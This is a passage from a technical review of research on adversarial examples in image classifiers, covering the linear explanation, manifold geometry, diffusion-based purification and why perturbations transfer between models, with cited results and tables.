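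f(x) = (1/√k) · Σᵢ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

where k is the number of hidden units, ψ the activation function and the sign of f the class. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1. The input x has d values and length √d.

With high probability, the score f(x) and the length of its gradient are both on the order of 1, whatever the dimension. If ψ is smooth, the gradient changes by at most about R/√d over a step of length R, ignoring logarithmic factors. Changing the sign of the score takes a step of length around 1. The gradient hardly changes over that distance in high dimensions, since √d is 388 for an input with 150,528 values. A single step along the gradient therefore reaches an adversarial example, and the step is tiny compared with the input.

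A ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, but Bubeck and colleagues prove that it stays nearly constant over these distances. For example, in a network with a million hidden units and 150,528 input values, a step of length 3 in a random direction changes each unit's input by about 3/√150,528, or 0.008. Only units already very close to zero switch, roughly 2,500 of them. Each switch adds or removes a random vector of length 1/1,000 in the gradient. Together, the switches change the gradient by about 0.05, which is 7% of its length of about 0.7.

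Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. However, the theorems apply only to networks with a limited number of hidden units, which left open whether extremely wide networks are also vulnerable. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit and extended the result to deeper networks and a much broader class of activation functions. They prove that the network is approximately linear only along the gradient direction, which is all a one-step attack needs. They also note that concentration of measure explains why errors lie near most inputs, but not why one gradient step finds them.

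*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves that adversarial examples exist for these networks at any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width. The proof relies on concentration of measure and gives no method of finding the perturbation, so it is not evidence that the networks are close to linear. Its bound also depends on the number of values at each position in the input. A colour photograph has only three per pixel, which is too few for a useful guarantee unless the first layer reads non-overlapping patches that can each count as one position.

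All these theorems describe networks before training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, studied how much of this structure remains after training. They computed one-step perturbations for many images, labelled each perturbation with the class of its image, and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the perturbation alone.

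For a random two-layer ReLU network, a linear classifier can provably separate the perturbations of the two classes without error. The gradient at any image is proportional to the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units, which are about half of all units. The sum over all units is a fixed direction whose cosine similarity with each of these gradients is about 0.71. An attack moves images of one class along the gradient and images of the other class against it, so the fixed direction separates the two sets of perturbations. The proof also covers networks whose weights moved only slightly during training.

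In experiments outside these conditions, including training with larger learning rates, the separation was no longer perfect, but a linear classifier could still recognise the class much more accurately from the perturbations than from the images. Training appears to weaken the common linear component without removing it.

### Ignoring non-linearity on the way back

If transfer comes from a linear component that networks share, adversarial examples should transfer better when the attacker treats the source model as more linear than it is. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) tested this on VGG-19, a convolutional network with 93.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

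They first removed the ReLUs from its last two blocks, which made the later part of the network linear but reduced the network's accuracy, and then trained it further to recover. They also tried linear backpropagation, which leaves the model unchanged. This method processes the image as usual, then computes the gradient as if the later ReLUs were absent, so the gradient passes through inactive ReLUs that would normally block it. In the random two-layer network, this would give the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all units. According to Bubeck and colleagues, a step in that direction fools the network whatever the input.

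The table gives untargeted success rates at a max-norm budget of 0.03 on VGG-19 and a receiving model, Wide ResNet. The many-step attack repeats the fast gradient sign method with small steps, much like PGD.

| Source of the gradient | One step, VGG-19 | One step, Wide ResNet | Many steps, VGG-19 | Many steps, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-19 | 66.68% | 39.52% | 99.96% | 64.32% |
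| Later ReLUs removed, no further training | 45.00% | 28.70% | 90.86% | 76.70% |
| Later ReLUs removed, best amount of further training | 82.28% | 55.38% | 99.66% | 91.36% |
| Linear backpropagation | 92.50% | 55.64% | 100.00% | 91.60% |

Linear backpropagation also improved transfer on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 as the source model and five other networks as receiving models, it raised the average success rate of the many-step attack from 22.18% to 46.24% at a budget of 0.03, and from 38.64% to 75.53% at 0.05.

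Guo and colleagues describe the hypothesis as partially verified, and that seems right. The results support the idea that different networks share a linear component. They also imply that ordinary networks are far from linear, because ignoring the ReLUs would otherwise have made little difference. More linearity did not always help. Without further training, the model with fewer ReLUs classified poorly, and its one-step perturbations transferred less well than the original model's. An attack that disturbs a network's intermediate layers, without linear backpropagation, reached 67.76% on ImageNet at a budget of 0.05, so other methods may achieve much of the same gain.

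### What the gap between one step and many steps measures

If the loss were exactly linear, one gradient-sign step would find the best perturbation and further steps would add nothing. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) uses this fact to compare how smooth models are. As adversarial training progressed on CIFAR-10, its two baseline models became much more vulnerable to a ten-step attack than to a one-step attack.

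The gap was also large for the ordinary VGG-19 in the table. One step fooled it on 66.68% of the images and many steps on 99.96%, so about a third of the images had an adversarial example within the budget that a single step missed. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that after a step of size α the loss has risen by

sα − cα²/2

where s is the initial slope and c the curvature. The loss is highest at α = s/c and back at its starting value at α = 2s/c, so a step of fixed size can overshoot. *SORA* (2026) uses a second-order approximation of this kind to choose the step size for one-step attacks during training.

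Overshooting is only part of the explanation. With the same step size, linear backpropagation raised one-step success on VGG-19 itself from 66.68% to 92.50%. So for most of the images where the exact gradient failed, a single step in a different direction would have worked. This fits a network whose slope is erratic over very short distances and steadier over longer ones.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the curvature of the loss for a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet. They divided the curvature in the most curved direction by the length of the gradient. The table compares three ways of training the network and gives each one's robust accuracy at a max-norm budget of 4/255.

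| Training | Robust accuracy | Average gradient length | Average curvature relative to gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 28.7 | about 10,000 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 51.58% | 0.31 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 56.12% | 0.31 | 2.17 |

At a relative curvature of 10,000, a step of 0.0001 can change the gradient by its own length. A perturbation that uses the whole budget is much longer, with an L2 norm of about 6. This is hard to reconcile with a nearly linear loss. But the curvature figure is for the direction of greatest curvature, which may not be the direction of the attack, and it varies so much between images that a few extreme cases may dominate the average.

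Part of the curvature also comes from the loss function. Even in logistic regression, where the score is exactly linear, the gradient of the loss grows almost 150-fold as the score moves from 5 to −5. The loss function alone is unlikely to explain a figure of 10,000, because relative curvature in logistic regression cannot exceed the length of the weight vector.

The penalty in the table is evidence for the linear explanation. It penalizes the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's elements, which determines the damage in the linear approximation. Training with this penalty alone, on only unaltered images, achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. However, the penalty also reduced the curvature, so the gain does not come purely from a smaller slope.

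Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Across several training methods, a network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on its average gradient size. They limited perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, little more than one brightness step, and a linear approximation is most accurate over such short distances.

Networks trained against one-step attacks show that adversarial examples do not require a nearly linear loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. At epoch 57 of 100, it classified 52% of images correctly under that attack but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

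*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) describes the loss surface that such training produces. It measures non-linearity as the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x)|

Adversarial training with only one or two gradient steps left a jagged loss surface. Penalising γ instead, also with two steps, gave a smooth one and 44.50% accuracy under the study's strongest attack.

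The robust networks in these experiments are closer to linear than ordinary ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that more non-linear models would be harder to fool. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the input, and relative curvature was several thousand times lower in the robust Swin Transformers. A linear function can resist small perturbations if its slope is small enough, and the robust transformers' gradients were on average about 90 times shorter than the ordinary one's.

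## Do adversarial examples leave the manifold of natural images?

Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". If so, an attacker only needs to move an input off the manifold. The boundary explanation relies on much the same idea. It therefore matters whether the perturbations that attacks find leave the manifold, and whether leaving it causes the errors.

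### Noise that networks label with confidence

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1 per pixel) to classifiers trained on MNIST. The noise contained no digits, so they counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. They also gave 1,000 noise images to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Noise images assigned to a class | Average confidence when wrong |
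|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit, MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear explanation predicts this pattern. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, while the response of an RBF unit fades. The most extreme linear scores therefore go to inputs unlike anything in the training set.

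The errors were spread unevenly over the classes, with the maxout network labelling 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. But an attacker could usually get a chosen class by taking one gradient step from a noise image. On CIFAR-10, this worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to reject all the Gaussian noise, but a single gradient step from a noise image could still fool it.

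These inputs are much further from the data than adversarial examples are. About two thirds of the noise values fall outside the valid pixel range of 0 to 1, and a noise image has an L2 norm of about 28, compared with 7 for the perturbations in the same paper's MNIST attacks. The experiment shows that networks are confident where there are no data. It does not show whether a slightly altered digit that a person can still read easily is also off the manifold.

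### Three meanings of "off the manifold"

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different properties, and an image can have one without the others.

Some researchers say an image has left the manifold when it has a low probability under the data distribution. To measure this, they train a generative model that assigns a probability to every image. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites PixelDefend, a 2017 defence whose developers used such a model and found that adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability. But harmless changes can also make an image less probable. Suppose images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Shifting an average image by 0.5 in the first direction makes it about 1% less probable, while the same shift in the second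 makes it 270,000 times less probable, whether or not any classifier responds. Rare but genuine photographs also get low probabilities.

Other researchers take leaving the manifold to mean that the image lies some distance from a surface fitted to real images. They measure the distance to the closest point on the surface. The result depends on the fit, since a surface with too few dimensions also misses real images. A random perturbation of n pixel values has only about √(k/n) of its length along a surface with k dimensions, so when k is much smaller than n, almost any change moves the image off the surface. A fair test therefore has to compare adversarial perturbations with random ones.

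The third meaning of "off the manifold" is that a generative model cannot produce the image. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and researchers search for the code whose output is closest to the given image. If nothing comes close, they conclude that the image is off the manifold. But the search may miss the closest output, and generators can fail to produce some real images. Generators also produce malformed images that no real process would have made, so finding a close match doesn't prove that an image is on the manifold.

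### A dataset with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, constructed a dataset with a known manifold so that they would not have to fit one. The dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with each letter shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the manifold for a given letter and font has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. They attacked classifiers using gradient steps, limiting the perturbation to a max norm of 0.3 and stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the six numbers that gave the closest image on the manifold.

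The search nearly always led back to the original image. The distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was therefore about the length of the perturbation, which means that the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The result was the same on EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, where the flat space spanned by 50 neighbouring images served as an approximation of the unknown manifold. Some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so an image in which an attacker has changed them has no chance of occurring naturally.

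They also give an argument for why this should happen. Suppose a classifier has learned its task so well that the loss is constant on the manifold around an image. A tiny step t along the manifold changes the loss by

t · ∇loss

which must then be zero for every such t. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient heads straight off it.

The measured right angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because random noise would give nearly the same angle. A random perturbation of 784 values has only about 9% of its length along six given dimensions, so its distance from them is 99.6% of its length. For the 50 dimensions used on EMNIST, that distance is 97%. The experiment shows that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, but it doesn't show that attacks move off the manifold more than random noise does.

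### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples on the manifold, by changing the latent code instead of the pixels:

max over ζ of loss( f(dec(z + ζ)), y )

Here dec is the generator, z the latent code of the original image, and ζ a change of at most 0.3 to each number in the code. The experiments on FONTS used the true generator. Those on the other datasets used a separate generator trained for each class, so that the altered image should still belong to its original class.

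On-manifold adversarial examples exist, but they were considerably harder to find than ordinary ones. An on-manifold attack might rotate a letter, remove the tail of an 8 or take the collar off a pullover, rather than add the usual noise.

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning images that the data distribution could have produced and that the classifier gets wrong. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Test error and on-manifold success rate were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on FashionMNIST, where the generators were less accurate. Training on on-manifold examples also reduced test error, most clearly on FONTS, where the generator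 was exact.

This evidence suggests that networks are separately vulnerable to adversarial examples on and off the manifold, and that more data fixes only the on-manifold vulnerability. Even a network with low test error can still have on-manifold adversarial examples, as the experiment with concentric spheres showed.

Xiao and colleagues extended the comparison to larger images and concluded that on-manifold examples deserve more attention. They ran PGD on either the pixels or the latent code of a generator, and used adversarial training to defend networks against either attack or both. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack.

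| Training | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, latent attack | ImageNet, pixel attack | ImageNet, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Against pixel attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Against latent attacks | 3.21% | 26.66% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| Against both | 49.77% | 28.54% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against either on-manifold or off-manifold attacks gave little protection from the other kind, which supports the idea that they exploit separate weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to off-manifold perturbations raising the loss more, so that adversarial training on pixels mostly selects them as examples and neglects on-manifold ones.

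They also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than pixel attacks, but the table is not enough to show this, because a change of 0.1 in a latent code does not correspond to a fixed change in pixels. They acknowledge that the altered image can be far from the original. On MNIST, the pixel attack was stronger against an ordinary network.

### How long on-manifold perturbations have to be

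Shamir and colleagues compared the pixel-space lengths of perturbations along the image manifold and perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. To find the manifold's local directions, they changed each number in the code slightly and recorded how the reconstruction changed. They then ran PGD three times on each image: once without restriction, once with every step projected onto those directions, and once with every step projected onto the directions perpendicular to them.

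| Images | Manifold dimensions | On-manifold length, relative to unrestricted | Off-manifold length, relative to unrestricted | On-manifold length expected for an evenly spread gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

Keeping the perturbation on the manifold made it several times longer, while keeping it off the manifold barely lengthened it. The on-manifold perturbations made visible, meaningful changes. To turn a 7 into a 9, the attack added a loop at the top, and to turn a plane into a bird, it coloured the plane and shortened its wings. The off-manifold perturbations were faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were too small to see because they were spread over so many pixels.

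Counting dimensions explains most of the difference in these ratios, which might otherwise suggest that networks are especially weak off the manifold. If the score is roughly linear, restricting an attack to k of the n directions lengthens the perturbation by the ratio of the gradient's full length to the length of its part in those k directions. For a gradient spread evenly over all n directions, that ratio is √(n/k), which gives the last column. The measured on-manifold perturbations were somewhat longer than this predicts on CIFAR-10 and shorter on the other two datasets. In a similar comparison, Shamir and colleagues found that random vectors were about as close to perpendicular to the manifold as the PGD perturbations.

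The autoencoder's fitted surface is also rather far from the photographs. Its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images lie a reported 7.88 from the originals on average, while an unrestricted adversarial perturbation is only about 0.3 long. The experiment can therefore compare directions, but it cannot show where an adversarial example lies relative to the true manifold.

Xiao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by giving the attacker the same number of high-variance and low-variance directions. For each class in CIFAR-10, they took the 500 principal components with the most variance and the 500 with the least, and ran PGD within each set under the same L2 budget. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy against attacks in the high-variance directions, 22% against attacks in the low-variance ones, and 5.27% against unrestricted PGD.

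The attacker gained more per direction where the data vary most, which counts against the view that vulnerability is concentrated in directions where the data hardly vary. However, 500 principal components are a very rough approximation of the manifold. Pope and colleagues' estimates of ImageNet's dimension were no higher than 43, and a flat 500-dimensional space contains many smooth, meaningless patterns as well as the photographs.

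The simplest reading of these experiments is that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold because nearly all directions lead off it, and the attacker uses whatever directions are available.

### How much of image space a class fills

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measures how much of image space a network assigns to each class. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample this manifold, the researchers started from uniform random noise, took gradient steps that raised the probability of the class, clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and stopped as soon as the probability passed 90%.

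They estimated the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal components:

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

This estimate equals 10 if ten directions share all the variance equally, and 3,072 if every direction in CIFAR-10 pixel space has the same variance. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2 to the power 1/d, which is 2 on a line and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Like other neighbour-based estimates, it understates high dimensions, so it gives only lower bounds for the networks.

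| Network | Dimensions of image space | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour method gave about 20 dimensions per class for natural CIFAR-10 images, while the WideResNet's classes had at least 500. CLIP matches images to captions, so the researchers used high similarity to a caption in place of a class probability. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

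The researchers conclude that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of image space that every image is close to every class. To make this quantitative, they modelled a class as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions and sides of length 1. Take a random point in the cube. In each direction, its offset from the ellipsoid's centre has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12, or 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so the full offset counts there. In the other d directions, the point typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

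(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072, a large ellipsoid of 20 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 509, almost as far as another random point, at 512. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, the researchers' simulation gave about 50. (The simplified formula gives about 11.)

The calculation only partly supports the conclusion. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while a perturbation within the usual max-norm budget of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.7. The distance also depends on the radii as much as on the dimension. If the full-dimensional ellipsoid had radii of 1, the squared distance would be about 468, so a class can span every dimension and still be far from most images.

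The measured dimensions may also reflect the noise from which the samples started. Strictly, the set of inputs given a class probability above 90% has all 3,072 dimensions for any network with a continuous output, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, and they began as noise that varied equally in every direction. If a short step is enough to reach the class, the samples are still mostly noise. A million images of uniform noise, as many as the samples used for CIFAR-10, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. Samples started from photographs should vary mostly as photographs do, and so give a far lower ratio.

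The value of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects how close noise is to every class of an ordinary network, which extends a 2014 finding by Goodfellow and colleagues. The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because people recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures, not just in clean photographs.

### The trend across 18 networks

If large perceptual manifolds cause the vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller ones. The researchers tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds of lower dimension, and the distance from a random starting image to the class was greater. The squared distance was nearly zero for the networks with the highest dimensions and about 600 for those with the lowest. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, which is still about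 25 times that of natural images. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend.

Samples from ordinary networks looked like noise, but some from the most robust network pictured in the study (71.07% robust accuracy) were recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These recognisable samples came from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

This is a correlation, and part of it follows from the method. Each sample is the starting noise plus the displacement needed to reach the class, so a network that requires a large displacement will tend to give samples that look less like noise and have a lower participation ratio. Robust accuracy also depends on how far an image is from other classes. In the experiments, distances measured from photographs closely tracked those measured from noise and were slightly shorter. The distances are therefore relevant to real attacks,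 but this result does not separate the effect of dimension from that of distance.

The 90% threshold is also higher relative to a robust network's usual confidence. Ordinary networks often exceed 95% confidence on real test images, whereas robust ones typically reach only 60 to 70%. For a robust network, the samples are therefore far more extreme examples of a class than the test images.

One network in the study counts against the claim that robustness requires a low dimension. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of its samples were recognisable. The study only compared existing networks. A direct test of the claim would lower the dimension without adversarial training and then measure robustness.

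### Moving images back with diffusion models

If adversarial examples are off the manifold, moving them back should remove the error. This kind of defence is called adversarial purification, and it now mostly uses diffusion models. *NAPPure* (2025) describes the usual method as moving the image towards higher estimated probability density until it is back near the manifold. Typically the defender adds noise to the image and then uses the diffusion model to remove it. *NADD* (2026) explains that this should work because the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as the noise grows. However, too much noise destroys the content of the image.

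*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that purifying adversarial CIFAR-10 images increased their average L2 distance to the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. As a collection, the purified images did resemble clean images more closely than the adversarial images had, which is what one would expect if the attack had moved the adversarial images off the data distribution. But the measure of resemblance relies on a neural network's internal representation, which adversarial perturbations may also disturb. Across purification methods, closer resemblance did not reliably go with higher robustness.

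Much of purification's apparent protection came from randomness. Purification adds different noise each time, so an attacker computes the gradient for one version of the defence and the attack is tested against another. Under PGD, accuracy was 71.9% with changing noise and 23.7% when Liu and Wei used the same noise for the attack and the test.

They explain the remaining protection by the way diffusion models shrink differences between images. In a simplified model where the data follow a normal distribution, each purification step of size h multiplies a perturbation along a direction with variance v by

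1 − h/v

With h = 0.005, a perturbation along a direction of variance 0.01 halves at each step and nearly disappears after ten. Along a direction of variance 9, more than 99% remains after ten steps. Purification therefore removes off-manifold perturbations and preserves on-manifold ones. In the actual diffusion model, with the noise held fixed, random perturbations shrank to about 23% of their length. Liu and Wei used this figure and the smallest perturbations that fooled the classifier without purification to predict an accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

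Shrinking off-manifold perturbations thus protects the classifier. This is better evidence that such perturbations contribute to its errors than the fact that they are perpendicular to the manifold. Some attacks still succeed, but this does not show that on-manifold adversarial examples are common, because the prediction depends only on perturbations getting shorter.

*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern in CLIP, whose internal representations of adversarial images have more weight in directions that clean images rarely use. But a representation can leave its usual range even if the image stays on the image manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that when an attack drifts off the manifold, it exploits artefacts specific to the source model.

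## What makes a perturbation transfer to another model?

Many perturbations made to fool one model also fool separately trained models. A perturbation that exploited only artefacts specific to its source model should fail on the others, so the models must share something an attacker can use. Explanations of transfer differ on what the models share.

| Explanation | What two models must share | When transfer should be strongest |
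|---|---|---|
| Linear | Similar effective weights | When the models' gradients are similar |
| Boundary | Boundaries that run close to the data in the same directions | When the models overfitted the same training images, if overfitting tilts the boundaries |
| Feature | The same predictive but fragile patterns | When the perturbation also contains information about the classes |
| Superposition | The same overlaps between features | When the training data have the same correlations |
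| Concentration | Nothing in particular | No prediction |

Transfer between models trained on similar data doesn't favour any one of these explanations, because such models probably have similar weights, features and overlaps. Measuring what two models share is more informative, as is constructing perturbations that fool one model but not the others.

### How many directions two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much choice an attacker has in finding a perturbation that fools two networks. For each image, they searched for as many perturbations as possible that each fooled the source model and were all at right angles to one another.

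Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient g, and the attacker has to raise it by γ using a perturbation of length ε. The cosine similarity between the perturbation and the gradient must then be at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² perpendicular perturbations can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. For example, if a step of length 1 along the gradient is enough to fool the model and perturbations can have length up to 5, α is 0.2 and up to 25 perpendicular perturbations can meet this condition.

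On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, a fully connected source network had 44 such directions per image on average, and about 25 of them also fooled a deeper fully connected network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. Between two convolutional networks, only two of the source's roughly 15 directions transferred.

The figure of 25 dimensions therefore applies to one pair of simple networks under a large perturbation budget. In the linear approximation, the number of directions grows with the square of the budget, so halving the budget would leave about a quarter as many.

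Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. Starting from an MNIST digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or further along the same line. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum should therefore often fool both. This fits the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which minimum-size perturbations transferred modestly, but far better when lengthened.

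For most pairs of models, the decision boundaries were also close together in random directions and along lines towards digits of another class. The models seem to have learned similar functions overall, rather than just sharing a few weaknesses. When the source model was a support vector machine, however, the boundaries were much farther apart in the adversarial direction.

An attacker may not need a source model. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, rescaled it to a length of 4, and used it to push every 3 and 7 towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. So a direction computed from the class averages alone worked against all three models, as the linear explanation would predict. But the perturbations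 were large enough to leave a faint trace of the other digit in some images, and they worked least well on the convolutional network.

### Accurate models that do not share a weakness

Perturbations do not always transfer, even between two vulnerable models trained on the same images. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic classifier that distinguish 3s from 7s. On the original digits, perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two more than 60% of the time.

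They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image. The pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so their product predicted the class perfectly. A quadratic classifier can compute that product, but a linear one cannot, so the linear classifier still has to use the rest of the digit.

Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but the perturbations no longer transferred between them. The usual changes across the digit still fooled the linear classifier, and changes to the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both classifiers at once.

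The example is artificial, but it shows with trained classifiers that errors near every image are not enough for perturbations to transfer. The models must also respond to the same patterns.

### Why simple models must share a direction

For linear classifiers that fit the same data, a shared direction must exist. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved this using the classifier with the widest possible margin, meaning the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest training image. Let w* be that classifier's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. If the training images are xᵢ, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, a standard result about support vector machines gives

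w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and offset b, that labels all the training images correctly. For every image, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive. Therefore

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

We can insert b in the middle step because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. So the weights of every classifier that separates the data point at least partly along w*. Moving an image of class +1 against w* lowers its score in all of these classifiers, and a long enough step changes the label they assign.

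The step need not be small. The bound that Charles and colleagues derive for its length works out at

Dγ* / γ

where D is the distance from the image to the classifier's boundary, γ the classifier's margin and γ* the widest possible margin. If the classifier's margin is half the widest, the shared step is at most twice as long as the shortest step that fools it. But if the boundary is strongly tilted, in the way Tanay and Griffin described, γ is tiny and the shared step may have to cross the whole gap between the classes. A person would then see the change. The theorem guarantees a shared direction, but not a shared small perturbation.

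Charles and colleagues extend the argument to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. A classifier that generalises well also labels most of the other classifier's training images correctly. Both classifiers separate the classes on the images they both label correctly, so the proof applies to those images. This helps explain why perturbations can transfer between models that share no training images.

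The proof for networks instead relies on convexity. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and nonnegative output weights, which output class +1 if the weighted sum of the ReLU outputs exceeds a threshold. The inputs that such a network assigns to class −1 form a convex region, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the region also lies in it.

Let p be a training image of class −1 and q one of class +1. Because the region is convex and contains p but not q, we can find a flat surface that has the whole region on one side and q on the other. In symbols, there is a vector u and a number k such that u·z ≤ k for every z in the region, while u·q > k. It follows that

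u·(q − p) > 0

Moving any image x in the region along q − p raises u·x at a constant rate. Eventually u·x exceeds k, so the image leaves the region and the network outputs +1. The direction q − p doesn't depend on the network, so the same direction works for every network of this type that labels p and q correctly.

Trained networks normally have output weights of both signs, so their regions need not be convex. The shared direction also leads from an ordinary picture of one class to an ordinary picture of another, so moving along it probably changes the image visibly rather than adding faint noise.

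Charles and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST with 50 convolutional networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Perturbations transferred from one network to another and from one support vector machine to another. Perturbations made for networks also had some effect on support vector machines, but those made for support vector machines affected networks little more than random noise did.

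This fits poorly with the idea that all networks closely resemble one linear classifier, although the result depends on which linear classifier is used. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, perturbations from a heavily regularised linear model fooled networks about half the time, while the smaller perturbations from a weakly regularised model rarely did.

### A model in which leaving the manifold is enough

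Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, give a theory based on the data manifold. They assume that each classifier multiplies a score s(x), which reflects the content of the image, by a factor that depends on the distance d(x) from the manifold:

f(x) = s(x) · (r − d(x)) / (r + d(x))

The factor is 1 on the manifold and becomes negative at distances greater than r from it, which reverses the classification. If two classifiers have the same factor, off-manifold adversarial examples transfer between them, even if the source model is inaccurate on many natural images. Chen and Liu propose that this explains earlier experiments in which inaccurate source models still produced perturbations that transferred.

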